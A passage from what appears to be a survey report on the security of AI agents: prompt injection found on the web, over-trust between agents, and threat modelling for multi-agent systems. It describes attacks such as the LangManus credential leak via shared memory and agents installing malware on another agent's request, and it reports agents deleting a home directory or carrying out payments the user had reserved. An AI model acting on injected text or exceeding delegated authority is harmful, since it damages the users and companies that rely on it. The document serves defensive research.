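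Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2–3 billion web pages a month. Its researchers looked for known patterns of injected text, used a model to classify each match by purpose, and then checked the results by hand. Much of what they first found was educational material about prompt injection. The rest was mostly pranks, attempts to influence AI summaries or search rankings, and instructions for AI agents to stay away. Few pages contained attempts to steal data, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods security researchers published in 2025. Some pages contained instructions for agents to delete files, but Google thought these were unlikely to work.

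The malicious category nevertheless grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute number, so the base may be small. The archive also leaves out most social media, where the attack on Grok happened. A search for known patterns will miss text that resembles normal business writing, so the results probably understate the skill of the best attackers, who have the most reason to avoid those patterns. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published similar real-world evidence in the same week.

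Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, from March 2026, draws a more alarming conclusion from partly similar observations. Its researchers found live websites that tried to make agents buy a subscription, recommend a phishing site or delete a database. In December 2025, they found what they believe was the first real attempt to get a scam advertisement past an AI reviewer. One page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount contained 24 injection attempts.

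Unit 42 concludes that attackers are actively using indirect injection, but says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a working advertisement checker. Its severity ratings measure what the attacker wanted, so an instruction to delete a database is rated "critical" even if no agent with access to a database ever reads it. Google classed similar pages with pranks and experiments. The two companies disagree more about how much weight to give the attacker's intent than about what is on the web.

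Reports from later in the year suggest attackers are becoming more interested in money. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites trying to push agents into cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) described criminals developing tools for the purpose. By October, the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails written to deceive both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026). These reports suggest that criminals are investing in such attacks, but they do not establish that anyone lost money.

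There are far fewer confirmed cases of harm, and some that seem relevant involve a different kind of attack. Chen and colleagues mention a Chinese state-sponsored group that reportedly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets in September 2025. The attackers in that campaign were running the agent themselves. In the Nx incident of August 2025, which Matsuoka describes, malware already on developers' machines tried to use their installed coding agents to search for sensitive files. Both incidents show that agents are useful to attackers, but in neither did hostile content enter a victim's workflow and spread from there.

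In July 2025 an attacker used a credential with too many permissions to put a destructive instruction into an official release of the extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. Amazon found that a syntax error had kept the code from running, and issued a corrected version. The release process had not stopped the instruction, so the damage was prevented only by accident.

That leaves Cline and the Grok-linked wallet as the clearest cases of an outsider's text causing real harm through an agent. Anyone could see the result in both cases, as a package in a public registry or a payment on a public blockchain. A theft of documents through a flaw like EchoLeak would leave no public trace, and the victim's own logs might show only an employee asking a question. The small number of known victims is therefore better evidence of how often public sabotage and cryptocurrency theft happen than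 of how often company files are quietly copied.

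## Do agents trust one another's messages too much?

In a workflow with several agents, some never read anything an outsider wrote. The kitchenware shop's finance agent, for example, sees only the support agent's message that a customer is due $20. The message comes from inside the system in the expected form, and it does not show whether the idea for the refund came from the employee or the ticket.

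An agent trusts another agent too much if it acts on a relayed request that it would have refused or checked had the request come directly from the original sender. This is hard to avoid when the message doesn't identify the original sender.

### What a message leaves out

*PCM* (2026), a proposal for messages that carry their own evidence, points out that protocols such as Agent2Agent and MCP standardise how messages are framed, addressed and transported, but don't settle whether the receiving agent should believe what a message reports. A signature identifies the sender, but "a lying agent that signs with its own key signs its own lie". The proposal therefore routes each agent's tool calls through a separate service that records and signs them, and no agent holds a signing key. The finance agent could then confirm that the support agent fetched a ticket, but it couldn't confirm that the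 customer told the truth in it.

Agents also tend to drop uncertainty when they pass claims on. The support agent may read "the customer says the lid was cracked" and pass on "the lid was cracked". *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) examines whether ordinary handoffs keep the warning that a claim is unverified. It cites earlier work on "semantic laundering", in which a weakly supported claim becomes acceptable because it has passed through a trusted agent. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that when agents passed plain text along five-stage chains, the meaning of claims changed and unsupported details accumulated. Both problems shrank when each claim came with a separate record of its source and evidence. But the record does not verify or block anything, so a false claim with an accurate record would still reach the end of the chain.

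Some models also make poor use of information about where a claim came from. *LaunderBench* (2026) gave models five pages about an invented claim, with citations that led back to a weak source. GPT-4o-mini called the claim established in 96% of 100 scenarios, GPT-4.1-mini in 74% and GPT-4o in 72%. These are old models, and in a smaller comparison Claude Opus made no such mistakes while still accepting most well-supported claims. An explicit label of the source type eliminated the error in every model tested with one. The shop's software could easily add such a label, since it can identify which text came from a ticket.

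### The same attack from a user, a document and another agent

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents that could execute commands on a test machine would install malware on request. The malicious request came directly from the user, from a document the agent retrieved, or from another agent that had read such a document. The agents ran on 18 models available in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 and several Mistral and Qwen models.

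| Where the request came from | Models that installed the malware at least once | Combinations of model and prompt that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | About 74% |
| A retrieved document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | About 58% |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) | About 81% |

The middle column makes the models look more uniform than they were. The researchers tried each of six prompts up to three times on every model, and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt worked. By that standard, only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 resisted the document but gave in to another agent.

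The gap is clearer in the last column, which counts the detailed results for each prompt. Claude 4 Opus installed the malware for one of the six prompts when the request came from a document, and for five when it came from another agent. But Magistral Medium, a Mistral model, installed it for all six when the request came from a document, and for only four when it came from another agent.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. Their experiment shows that a model that refuses a request in one position may carry it out in another, but trust in other agents may not be the reason. The agent that ran the commands had standing instructions that other agents would invoke it to complete operations, so it was doing the job its designers had described. It also received the command without the pressuring text that accompanied the request in the other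 two tests, and that text may have made some models suspicious. To isolate the effect of trust, the researchers would have had to send one agent identical messages, labelled sometimes as a user's and sometimes as another agent's.

An agent's role seems to affect how readily it obeys other agents. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) tested how agents responded to unsafe requests from agents of higher or lower status. They complied more often when they had the lower status. An agent whose instructions describe it as a subordinate may therefore obey more readily than the same model would as an equal.

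Whether the attacks worked also depended on the tools available. The Calabrian researchers repeated their attacks on GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash with a tool meant only for testing network connections. Requests from users and documents still succeeded, but the request from another agent failed on all three models because the receiving agent extracted the network address it needed and ignored the rest. The attack through another agent worked again with a different limited tool that had more powerful options.

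In a later test, messages between agents were also the second most effective of three attack channels. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) attacked a system of six agents and succeeded 19% of the time through direct user input, 31% through messages between agents and 43% through tool results. Each channel had its own set of attacks, so part of the difference may come from the attacks themselves.

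### Shared memory and unchecked plans in LangManus

In August 2025, the AI security company SPLX tested LangManus, an open-source system in which several agents research a topic and write a report. A coordinator screens the user's request, a planner breaks it into steps, and a supervisor assigns the steps to agents that do research, write code or produce the final report. The planner used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and the others used GPT-4o-mini. All the agents shared one memory containing the whole conversation and every step so far.

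*The AI Agents That Trust Too Much* (Gojsalic and Dumančić, 2025) describes two successful attacks, both hidden in a request for a report on Gothic cathedrals. In one, the system delivered text the attacker had supplied instead of the report. The planner had added fields outside the expected format to its plan, and no software rejected them. The supervisor then prioritized the attacker's task.

In the other attack, the user received a normal report on cathedrals while the coding agent ran the attacker's program and leaked passwords and keys from a configuration file. The coordinator had blocked a less disguised version of the same request. This time, the planner described the attacker's task as a routine diagnostic step and left the program out of the plan, but the coding agent found it in the shared memory.

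The two attacks therefore need different fixes. A strict check on the plan's format would probably have stopped the replaced report, but it would not have stopped the leak, because that plan looked valid. If the coding agent had been able to read only its own assignment, it would have had no program to run. Denying it access to the configuration file would have protected the passwords even if it had run one.

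SPLX, which sells security products for such systems, ran every agent except the planner on a small, older model and gave no success rates. Its account also provides little evidence on whether the coding agent trusted the planner more than it would have trusted a user. Shared memory gave the coding agent the user's own text, so the attack bypassed the planner's message as much as it exploited it.

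### Delivering, approving and acting

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates three relations that are easy to confuse under the word "trust". Communication covers which agents can deliver messages to which others. Authorisation covers whose approval an action needs. Execution covers who can ask a tool to act, and whether the tool checks for that approval first.

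Their example is a $100 expense claim that nobody has properly approved. An agent forwards a signed message saying that the expense has been approved, though that agent may be authorized only to deliver messages, not to approve expenses. Another agent reads the message and asks the payment tool to pay. The tool then checks whether the signatures satisfy the company's rule, apply to this expense and action, and are recent enough.

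An attacker who wants the false claim to pass must control enough signers to satisfy the rule. The researchers call the smallest sufficient number the authority cut. If 𝒬ₓ is the collection of signer groups that can approve action *x*, and |*Q*| is the number of signers in a group *Q*, then

κ(*x*) = min |*Q*|, taken over all groups *Q* in 𝒬ₓ

If any one manager can approve an expense, the authority cut is one, and an attacker needs only one manager's credential to produce a valid proof. If the company requires any two of three managers, the cut is two, and one credential is not enough. Repeated signatures from the same manager count once, and agents that forward the claim or agree with it don't count toward approval, no matter how many there are.

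The authority cut gives the number of signers an attacker needs before the tool will accept a false claim. That number is reliable only if the signers hold independent credentials and the honest ones do not sign unsupported claims. If two managers' keys are on the same server, one break-in may be enough. One hostile document may also be enough if the "managers" are three agents that run on the same model and all read it, because whatever deceives one may deceive the others. Even when both conditions hold, the authority cut does not predict whether a model will ask for the payment.

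### How four models responded to false claims

Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, although some experiments covered fewer models. They gave the agent pairs of tasks containing the same claim, which was true in one task and false in the other. The agent could request the protected action, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing.

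They first varied the route a message took through other agents while keeping the final text the same, over 120 tasks and 12,480 model calls. None of the 27 comparisons showed a large effect, which they had defined in advance as at least ten percentage points with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. This does not rule out smaller effects, and it is less surprising given that the final agent received no explicit record of the route.

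Results changed when the agents along the way could rewrite the message. In one approval setting, the researchers compared how often the system acted on a false claim under the same two routes. The rate was 33.3 percentage points lower on one route for GPT-5.4 and 16.7 points lower for Claude, but 6.7 points higher for Llama and unchanged for Nemotron. Across all settings, ten of 27 comparisons showed a large effect for some model, but none of those effects appeared in three or more models. A designer could not use these results to pick a generally safe route. Because the route and the text changed together, the experiment also cannot separate their effects.

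Another experiment, on Claude and Nemotron, added authenticated proof that somebody had delegated authority to the sender. Both models then requested the action on false claims more often, by 33.3 to 41.7 points for Claude and 33.3 to 37.5 points for Nemotron. Requests on true claims rose by similar amounts, so the models relied on the sender more but did not get better at telling true claims from false ones. The text was the same in both cases, so they could hardly have told them apart. The experiment shows how strongly a credential can influence a model that has no other evidence, as is usually the case for the finance agent.

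In a further test with 60 tasks, the researchers varied what accompanied the claim. The form of the credential affected how the models responded, and the effect differed by model. The table shows how often each model requested the action when the claim was false.

| What accompanied the false claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron 3 Super | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signature | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
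| Wording that asserted authority | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| A verified sender, without authority to approve | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |
| Credentials that were out of date or for something else | 0% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Extra data that gave no authority | 0% | 83.3% | 95.0% |

Claude requested nothing on the true claims either, so its zeros are not evidence of good judgement. Nemotron acted more often when it was given extra data that should have made no difference. Llama acted on almost anything except visibly defective credentials, and it still acted on those nearly half the time.

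Each model faced 240 cases in which the claim was false and its proof was invalid. Nemotron requested the protected action in 52.1% of them and Llama in 54.2%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude. The payment tool's gate was certain to block all these requests, because the researchers had programmed it to reject every invalid proof and left no way around it. A single "attack success rate" would merge what the models requested with what the tool allowed. Measuring them separately shows that two of the four models had a serious problem with trust, even though none of their requests succeeded in this design.

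After each of the 257 refusals, the researchers gave the model an up-to-date record of the facts, and it chose a safe step every time. So even the models that had accepted a bad claim acted safely once they had reliable information.

A false claim passed the gate when enough signers were compromised to reach the authority cut, because it then carried a valid proof. Better models would not remove this limit. The researchers confirmed it only with Llama, having excluded other models partly because of how they behaved in a pilot, so the test shows that the failure can happen but not how often it would. Requiring more signers also had a drawback in an earlier experiment, where Claude acted on only 0.8% of the true claims under the two-of-three rule.

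### Delegation when nobody is attacking

An agent can also make a mistake by accepting an honest message that leaves something out. In July 2026, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, to clean up one project folder, but a subordinate agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the deletion and traced it to an agent with full access to the files, which the user's request had never authorised.

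*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this incident and studies the problem with 600 office tasks and no attacker. Each task includes work the agents should do and actions the user has reserved. In one, the agents check supplier payments and prepare a batch, but must not issue any payment until the user approves. They have tools for both preparing and issuing payments.

Averaged over five models, a single agent carried out a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks. Networks of equals, in which agents hand work directly to one another, did so in 0.7%, and hierarchies, in which supervisors divide the work among subordinates, did so in 11.7%. However, the hierarchies completed the most tasks, 97.1% compared with about 86%. Their rate of unauthorised actions was 2.7% with one level of supervisors and 19.8% with three. The deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and tool calls, so depth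 may not be the only cause.

More than seven in ten of the lost restrictions disappeared at the first handoff, when the supervisor restated the task. A subordinate that received "process the supplier payments" had no restriction to obey. Its mistake, if it made one, was to treat the supervisor's summary as complete.

Mixing models made this worse. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped or weakened the user's restriction in 44.7% of runs, the highest rate of any model. When Sol also filled the subordinate roles, its hierarchies carried out reserved actions in only 1.0% of tasks, because the subordinates refrained even when the restriction had been dropped or weakened. With the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano as the subordinate, hierarchies carried out reserved actions in 24.9% of tasks. All-Nano hierarchies averaged about 9%, so the mixed team did worse than a team of either model alone. Companies have a financial reason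 to build such mixed teams, and tests of Sol alone would not reveal the risk.

Xu and colleagues compared two ways to preserve the restriction. When a separate component checked each action against the user's original request, unauthorised actions fell in every set of models, and task completion dropped by only 1.6 points overall. When the agents instead passed a list of permissions down the chain, unauthorised actions stopped, but the agents narrowed the permissions too far as they handed them on. As a result, the system blocked up to 54.5% of the calls needed for legitimate work.

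### Layouts that are safer for one task and worse for another

Networks of equals did well in those tests, but that isn't enough reason for companies to abandon supervisors. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found no layout that was safest everywhere. The researchers gave harmful tasks to agents that controlled a browser, wrote code or operated a desktop computer. The layouts included a star, in which a central agent assigns work to specialists; a chain, in which each agent passes its output to the next; and a mesh, in which the agents delegate to one another freely.

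| Arrangement of GPT-4o agents | Browser | Coding | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star with four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The figures are the share of harmful tasks that the agents completed. The star was the most dangerous of the three arrangements for browsing and the least dangerous for the other work. Hagag and colleagues suggest that specialists in the browser star saw only single steps, such as clicking or filling in a form, and could not recognise the harm in the whole task. Agents in the mesh could see the goal. In coding, the chain resembled a normal engineering process, so a harmful request may have looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached later agents. The desktop results come from only 44 tasks, so one task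 changes them by more than two percentage points.

GPT-4o dates from 2024. GPT-5.4, which is better trained, completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement, while Qwen3-VL went from 9% as a single agent to 40% with two specialists. On the desktop, however, even GPT-5.4 completed more harmful tasks when one agent delegated to another (15.9%) than when it worked alone (11.4%).

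Shared memory had mixed effects in this study, unlike in LangManus, where it did so much damage. In coding tasks with GPT-4o, it raised the rate of completed harmful tasks from 17.5% to 23.8% in the star topology but lowered it from 20.6% to 15.0% in the mesh. More context can help an agent recognise a harmful task or complete it. The attacker in this study was always a malicious user, so these results may not hold for hostile text that enters through a document or another agent.

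### A general weakness or a choice of design?

Agents often trust one another's messages too much, but how often depends on the model, the role its designers give it and the tools it holds. Given the same unsigned false claims, Claude Sonnet 5 never asked to act, while Llama 4 Maverick almost always did. The 100% result from 2025 came from agents whose instructions told them to carry out other agents' operations, and a narrower tool made the same kind of attack fail.

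Information loss between agents is a more general problem. It occurred with and without an attacker, and a more capable model did not reliably prevent it, since GPT-5.6 Sol lost more of its users' restrictions than the weaker models did. A receiving agent that refuses when in doubt will also refuse legitimate requests. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, found this trade-off when they varied trust between agents in 19 scenarios. More trust led to more completed tasks but also more exposure of sensitive information, and the added risk varied by system.

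These conclusions rest on few studies, most of them on invented tasks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) covers 116 works, only 26 of which are about attacks on groups of agents or on the wider supply chain of tools. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested attacks that build up across sessions, such as a false claim that one agent stores and another retrieves a week later.

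The most useful change for the shop would be to check each refund against the employee's original request instead of the support agent's account of it.

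## What has to change in threat modelling?

The shop's designers could have discovered they needed this check before anyone sent a hostile ticket. Security engineers look for such gaps by building a threat model, a structured account of what a system must protect, from whom, where attacks can enter and what stops them. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents, builds on four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. The answers all depend on how the team draws the system, because the team will look for attacks only on the parts it has drawn.

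### The usual method, applied to the web form

Teams normally draw a data-flow diagram. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists its four basic elements: outside people and systems, processes, data stores, and the flows of data between them. The team marks the trust boundaries, then works through a checklist wherever data crosses one. The best-known checklist is Microsoft's STRIDE, named after six threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

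A team used to web applications might draw the kitchenware shop's ticket workflow like this, with a double line for a trust boundary:

```
Customer ‖ Web form → Ticket system → Support agent → Finance agent → Refund system
```

| Threat | What an attacker might do at the form | Usual safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Submit a ticket in another customer's name | Require a login |
| Tampering | Alter someone's ticket on its way to the shop | Encrypt the connection |
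| Repudiation | Deny having sent a ticket | Log the account and the time |
| Information disclosure | Read other customers' tickets | Check who owns each ticket |
| Denial of service | Flood the form with submissions | Limit the rate |
| Elevation of privilege | Run a script in an employee's browser session | Encode the text before displaying it |

A ticket that steers the support agent into requesting a refund gets past all six safeguards. The customer sends it under her own name, nobody alters it on the way, and it contains no script. The team never examines what happens to the right of the double line because everything there is in one trusted zone.

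Threat models normally treat the inside of a zone as safe. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a study of a healthcare system, defined eight trust boundaries and assumed that flows within each were secure because the parts trusted one another. That assumption can be reasonable when the zones are small, but in the shop's diagram one zone contains almost the whole attack.

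### Four assumptions behind the diagram

The web-form diagram assumes a fixed control flow, in which each arrow stands for something a programmer wrote. In a 2026 conference talk, *Every Component Passed Review*, Schneider points out that in an agent, the model's output determines what happens next. A diagram of what the agent normally does can therefore be badly misleading. For example, summarising a ticket never requires a refund, so a diagram of that task would omit the refund system even if the agent can reach it. The team has to draw everything that the agent's tools and credentials permit.

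The diagram also assumes the shop can classify an input when it arrives. But a ticket's free text has no fixed format to check, and other text enters later in the workflow, from account records, courier notices and tool descriptions. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) identifies four surfaces that an agent's work crosses (prompts, tools, data and context) and describes the trust designers place in them by default.

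The third assumption is that a component's behaviour follows from its code. A reviewer can read the refund system's code and work out what it will do with a given request, but can't do the same for a model. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) argues that traditional threat modelling targets deterministic flaws that don't carry over to machine learning, so it reinterprets the six threats. Tampering now includes contaminating the training data, and elevation of privilege becomes jailbreaking. The second change doesn't fit the shop well, because a customer who obtains a refund she had no power to approve has gained privilege in the original sense, even if the model said nothing it should have refused to say.

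Unit tests can still check the code around the model, such as a limit on refunds, but the model's own output varies, so Schneider's conclusion that "Unit tests prove nothing" is fair for the model itself. A team can close the SQL injection entry in its threat model once it has parameterised its queries, but it has to keep the prompt injection entry open, with the latest measured success rate beside it.

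Finally, teams often review one component at a time, which assumes that a fault does its damage where it occurs. That assumption was already doubtful for older software, as thefts that began with SQL injection showed. Schneider's counterexample is EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker use an email to extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. He says the email intake, the retrieval, the model call and the tool connectors would each have passed review. This slightly oversimplifies the attack, because the researchers also had to bypass three safeguards, but none of the four components alone could have sent data from a private file to an outsider.

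### The same ticket with a boundary at every hand-off

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, places trust boundaries wherever content, authority or stored state moves between parties with different privileges. Its examples include outside content entering the context, memory entering a session, an agent calling a tool and one agent messaging another. Applied to the shop, this produces a different diagram:

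```
Customer ‖ Ticket system ‖ ──┐
                Employee ‖ ──┤                   ┌── ‖ Account system
                 Courier ‖ ──┼── Support agent ──┼── ‖ Finance agent ‖ Refund system
           Tool supplier ‖ ──┤                   ├── ‖ Outgoing email
                  Memory ‖ ──┘                   └── ‖ Memory
```

The team now has to consider several threats that it had no reason to look for at the web form:

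| Crossing | Threat | STRIDE heading |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket system to support agent | The model takes the customer's sentence for the employee's request | Spoofing |
| Ticket system to support agent | A ticket keeps the agent working until it exhausts the shop's quota | Denial of service |
| Tool supplier to support agent | The supplier changes a tool's description after the shop has approved it | Tampering |
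| Support agent to account system | The agent edits a record that the customer has no right to change | Elevation of privilege |
| Support agent to outgoing email | Details from an account record reach an outsider | Information disclosure |
| Support agent to memory | A false refund policy remains after the ticket is gone | Tampering |
| Memory to support agent | The false policy returns looking like the shop's own | Spoofing |
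| Support agent to finance agent | The message leaves no record of who wanted the refund | Repudiation |
| Finance agent to refund system | The shop pays a refund that no employee requested | Elevation of privilege |

Memory threats can spread beyond one customer. OWASP describes a customer-service application whose agents share a memory. An attacker plants a false refund policy in that memory, other agents rely on the policy, and the company faces financial losses and disputes.

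All nine threats fit under STRIDE's existing categories, but the shop needed more boundaries on its diagram. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) supports this by applying STRIDE to a real program, OpenClaw, the agent that the Cline attacker installed on developers' machines. It finds three main trust boundaries and threats in four of the six categories. It splits tampering in two because untrusted text can enter the model's prompt and untrusted data can also steer the tools.

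Adding boundaries makes the threat model more work to complete. The web-form diagram has one crossing and six questions, while the redrawn one has 11 crossings and, if the team asks about every threat at each, 66 questions. To set priorities, the team can use the OpenClaw study's method of identifying what attacker-controlled data crosses each boundary, what privileged operation follows, and which component handles the transition. On that basis, the shop should spend much more time on the ticket's path to the refund system than on the employee's requests.

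Even 66 questions may not reveal an attack that must cross several trust boundaries in sequence. Schneider divides an agent system into five zones (inputs, planning, tools, memory and messages between agents), much as Trail of Bits did for browsers, and then draws attack trees, with the attacker's goal at the top and the conditions for reaching it underneath.

One of his examples is a customer-service system with four agents. The agent that talks to customers is the most exposed to attackers, and the one that modifies accounts and moves money has the most privilege. Ordinary messages connect them. The tree shows that the attack works only if several conditions all hold, including that the privileged agent accepts the exposed agent's claims without checking them and that the audit approves anything sent in the proper form. The team can then look for the condition it can most reliably remove.

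Schneider also suggests adding estimates to the tree, for example that a filter blocks about 85% of injections and another safeguard blocks about 70%. If their failures were independent, 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%, of attacks would pass both. But text that gets past one AI-based safeguard may well get past the other, so the true figure could be much closer to the 15% that pass the filter alone.

### What OWASP, MAESTRO and MITRE ATLAS add

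A team that has drawn the right boundaries still has to think of the attacks, and published lists can help. OWASP's guide describes 17 threats with suggested mitigations. A team finds the relevant ones by answering questions about the agent, such as whether it plans its own steps or relies on stored memory.

Two of the 17 threats concern people, who are easy to overlook on a data-flow diagram. An attacker may overwhelm human reviewers with requests or exploit the trust that users develop in an agent. A shop that counts an employee's approval as a safeguard should also list the employee's attention as something an attacker can exhaust. OWASP also has a shorter list of ten risks to agentic applications. Schneider uses it to name threats he has already found, because it doesn't show where in a system to look for them.

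The MAESTRO method extends STRIDE to agents by examining them in architectural layers. According to OWASP, it covers ordinary application and machine-learning threats as well as agent-specific ones. This breadth is useful because an old scripting flaw on the ticket page could do as much harm as a new kind of attack. The drawback is complexity. OWASP worries that formal methods deter newcomers and doesn't follow one in its own guide, but it does recommend that practitioners consider MAESTRO's extensions.

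MITRE ATLAS catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional systems. ATLAS entries describe what an attacker does, so they are most useful for filling in the branches of an attack tree or planning tests.

There is little evidence on how well any of this works in practice. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried three threat-modelling methods for AI systems on a real company's software, which reads customers' emails and generates market reports. They compared the results with OWASP's ten main risks for language-model applications.

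| Risk | STRIDE-based method | Method based on attack surfaces | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Found | Found | Found |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Improper handling of the model's output | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Supply-chain flaws | Missed | Missed | Missed |

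Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs. It is worrying that none of the three methods revealed this fault, because it is what allows a request for a summary to end in a refund. However, all three methods date from 2024, and MAESTRO was not among them. The researchers also tried them on only one system and counted only clear matches.

Seven of the company's developers then read the results and gave the highest ratings to ThreatFinderAI, the only method with its own software. They had not used any of the methods themselves. They asked for templates, a short training session and a connection to their ticketing system. A small company will need that kind of support to keep using a method that produces 66 questions.

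### Scoring the existing frameworks

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, March 2026) scores 16 security and governance frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. A framework gets 1 point for minimal guidance on a threat, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 for a direct and specific remedy. A framework's coverage is the share of threats on which it scores at least 2.

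| Framework | Coverage | Threats with a direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| US Defense Department's generative AI toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework scored 48.7%, and the lowest framework scored 6.2%. The weakest of the nine threat categories was non-determinism, the risks that arise because the same input can lead to different behaviour. It averaged 1.231 across the frameworks, barely above the minimum of 1. Data leakage averaged 1.340, and even the highest-scoring category, memory poisoning, averaged only 1.578.

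These scores measure how much relevant guidance a document contains, not whether following it stops attacks. The choice of threats also affects the ranking. The researchers used generative AI to propose about 1,700 candidates from technical descriptions of agent systems, and a certified specialist reviewed them. They describe the threats as plausible but not necessarily confirmed in any product. Every threat counts equally, so the 34 on non-determinism have almost five times the weight of the seven on injection, although most documented attacks on agents involve injection. OWASP, ATLAS and the Defense Department's toolkit all averaged 2.14 on injection.

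The abstract also claims that no framework covers a majority of any category, but the paper's numbers contradict this. A framework that covers 65.3% of all the threats must cover at least that share of at least one category. It is safer to conclude that the best frameworks address most of the listed threats, but usually with general advice.

### The Five Eyes guidance

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published joint guidance on AI agents. It groups the risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

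Their procurement scenario, in which an attacker gains a purchasing agent's authority through a minor tool, also shows how a threat model goes out of date. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates these permissions only when it deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. A diagram from the day of deployment would have shown the excessive access, but not the agents that later relied on the purchasing agent. To include them, the organisation would have had to redraw the diagram each time somebody connected something new.

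In the support-ticket scenario, the attacker gets in through an outside scheduling component whose privileges nobody had properly reviewed. Because the agents are poorly separated, the attacker can move on to those that handle billing and refunds. A third scenario starts with a small fault rather than an attack. The fault makes several agents replan and hand tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Agents then accept one another's invented results and one selects a malicious tool, so no single flaw explains the resulting damage.

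The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, to start with small, well-defined ones, and never to give agents broad or unrestricted access. They also want organisations to consider whether simplifying or dropping a repetitive process would be safer than automating it with an agent.

Following the advice literally would rule out much of what companies now want from agents. The kitchenware shop's agent reads customers' addresses and can start payments, so it probably fails on both counts. But the agencies seem to expect some riskier uses, because they also recommend human approval before high-impact actions and say that designers, not the agent, must decide when approval is necessary. For the shop, a sensible reading of the advice is to start with ticket summaries and build a new threat model before adding refunds.

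### Do agents need a new framework?

The agencies oppose making agent security a separate discipline. They argue that AI systems are IT systems because they run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats. Organisations should therefore manage them within existing security frameworks, using established practices such as access management, layered defences, monitoring and incident response. This can also prevent gaps in responsibility, because if a company gives its agents to a separate AI team, nobody may be responsible for a stolen credential that an agent held.

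Nguyen and colleagues argue that most existing frameworks assume a deterministic control flow, bounded trust boundaries, software that keeps no state between runs, and hostile inputs that defenders can identify. They say none of these assumptions holds for multi-agent systems. They see the risk as coming from how agents behave together, which a framework designed for fixed structures will miss.

The two sides partly mean different things by "framework". The agencies mainly mean how an organisation runs its security, including who owns a risk and who responds to an incident. Nguyen and colleagues score documents on the specific threats they address. A company could follow the agencies' advice on running its security and still have threat lists that include little about agents.

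The agencies also concede that traditional component-level analysis is insufficient for agents, and they recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and its security version, STPA-Sec. An analyst using STPA starts from a loss the organisation cannot accept and works back through the system's controls. In the shop, the loss might be money paid without authority. The analyst would identify that issuing a refund is unsafe whenever no employee has asked for it, then look for every way the workflow could let that happen. Unlike a review of individual components, this can uncover a failure in which every part works as designed.

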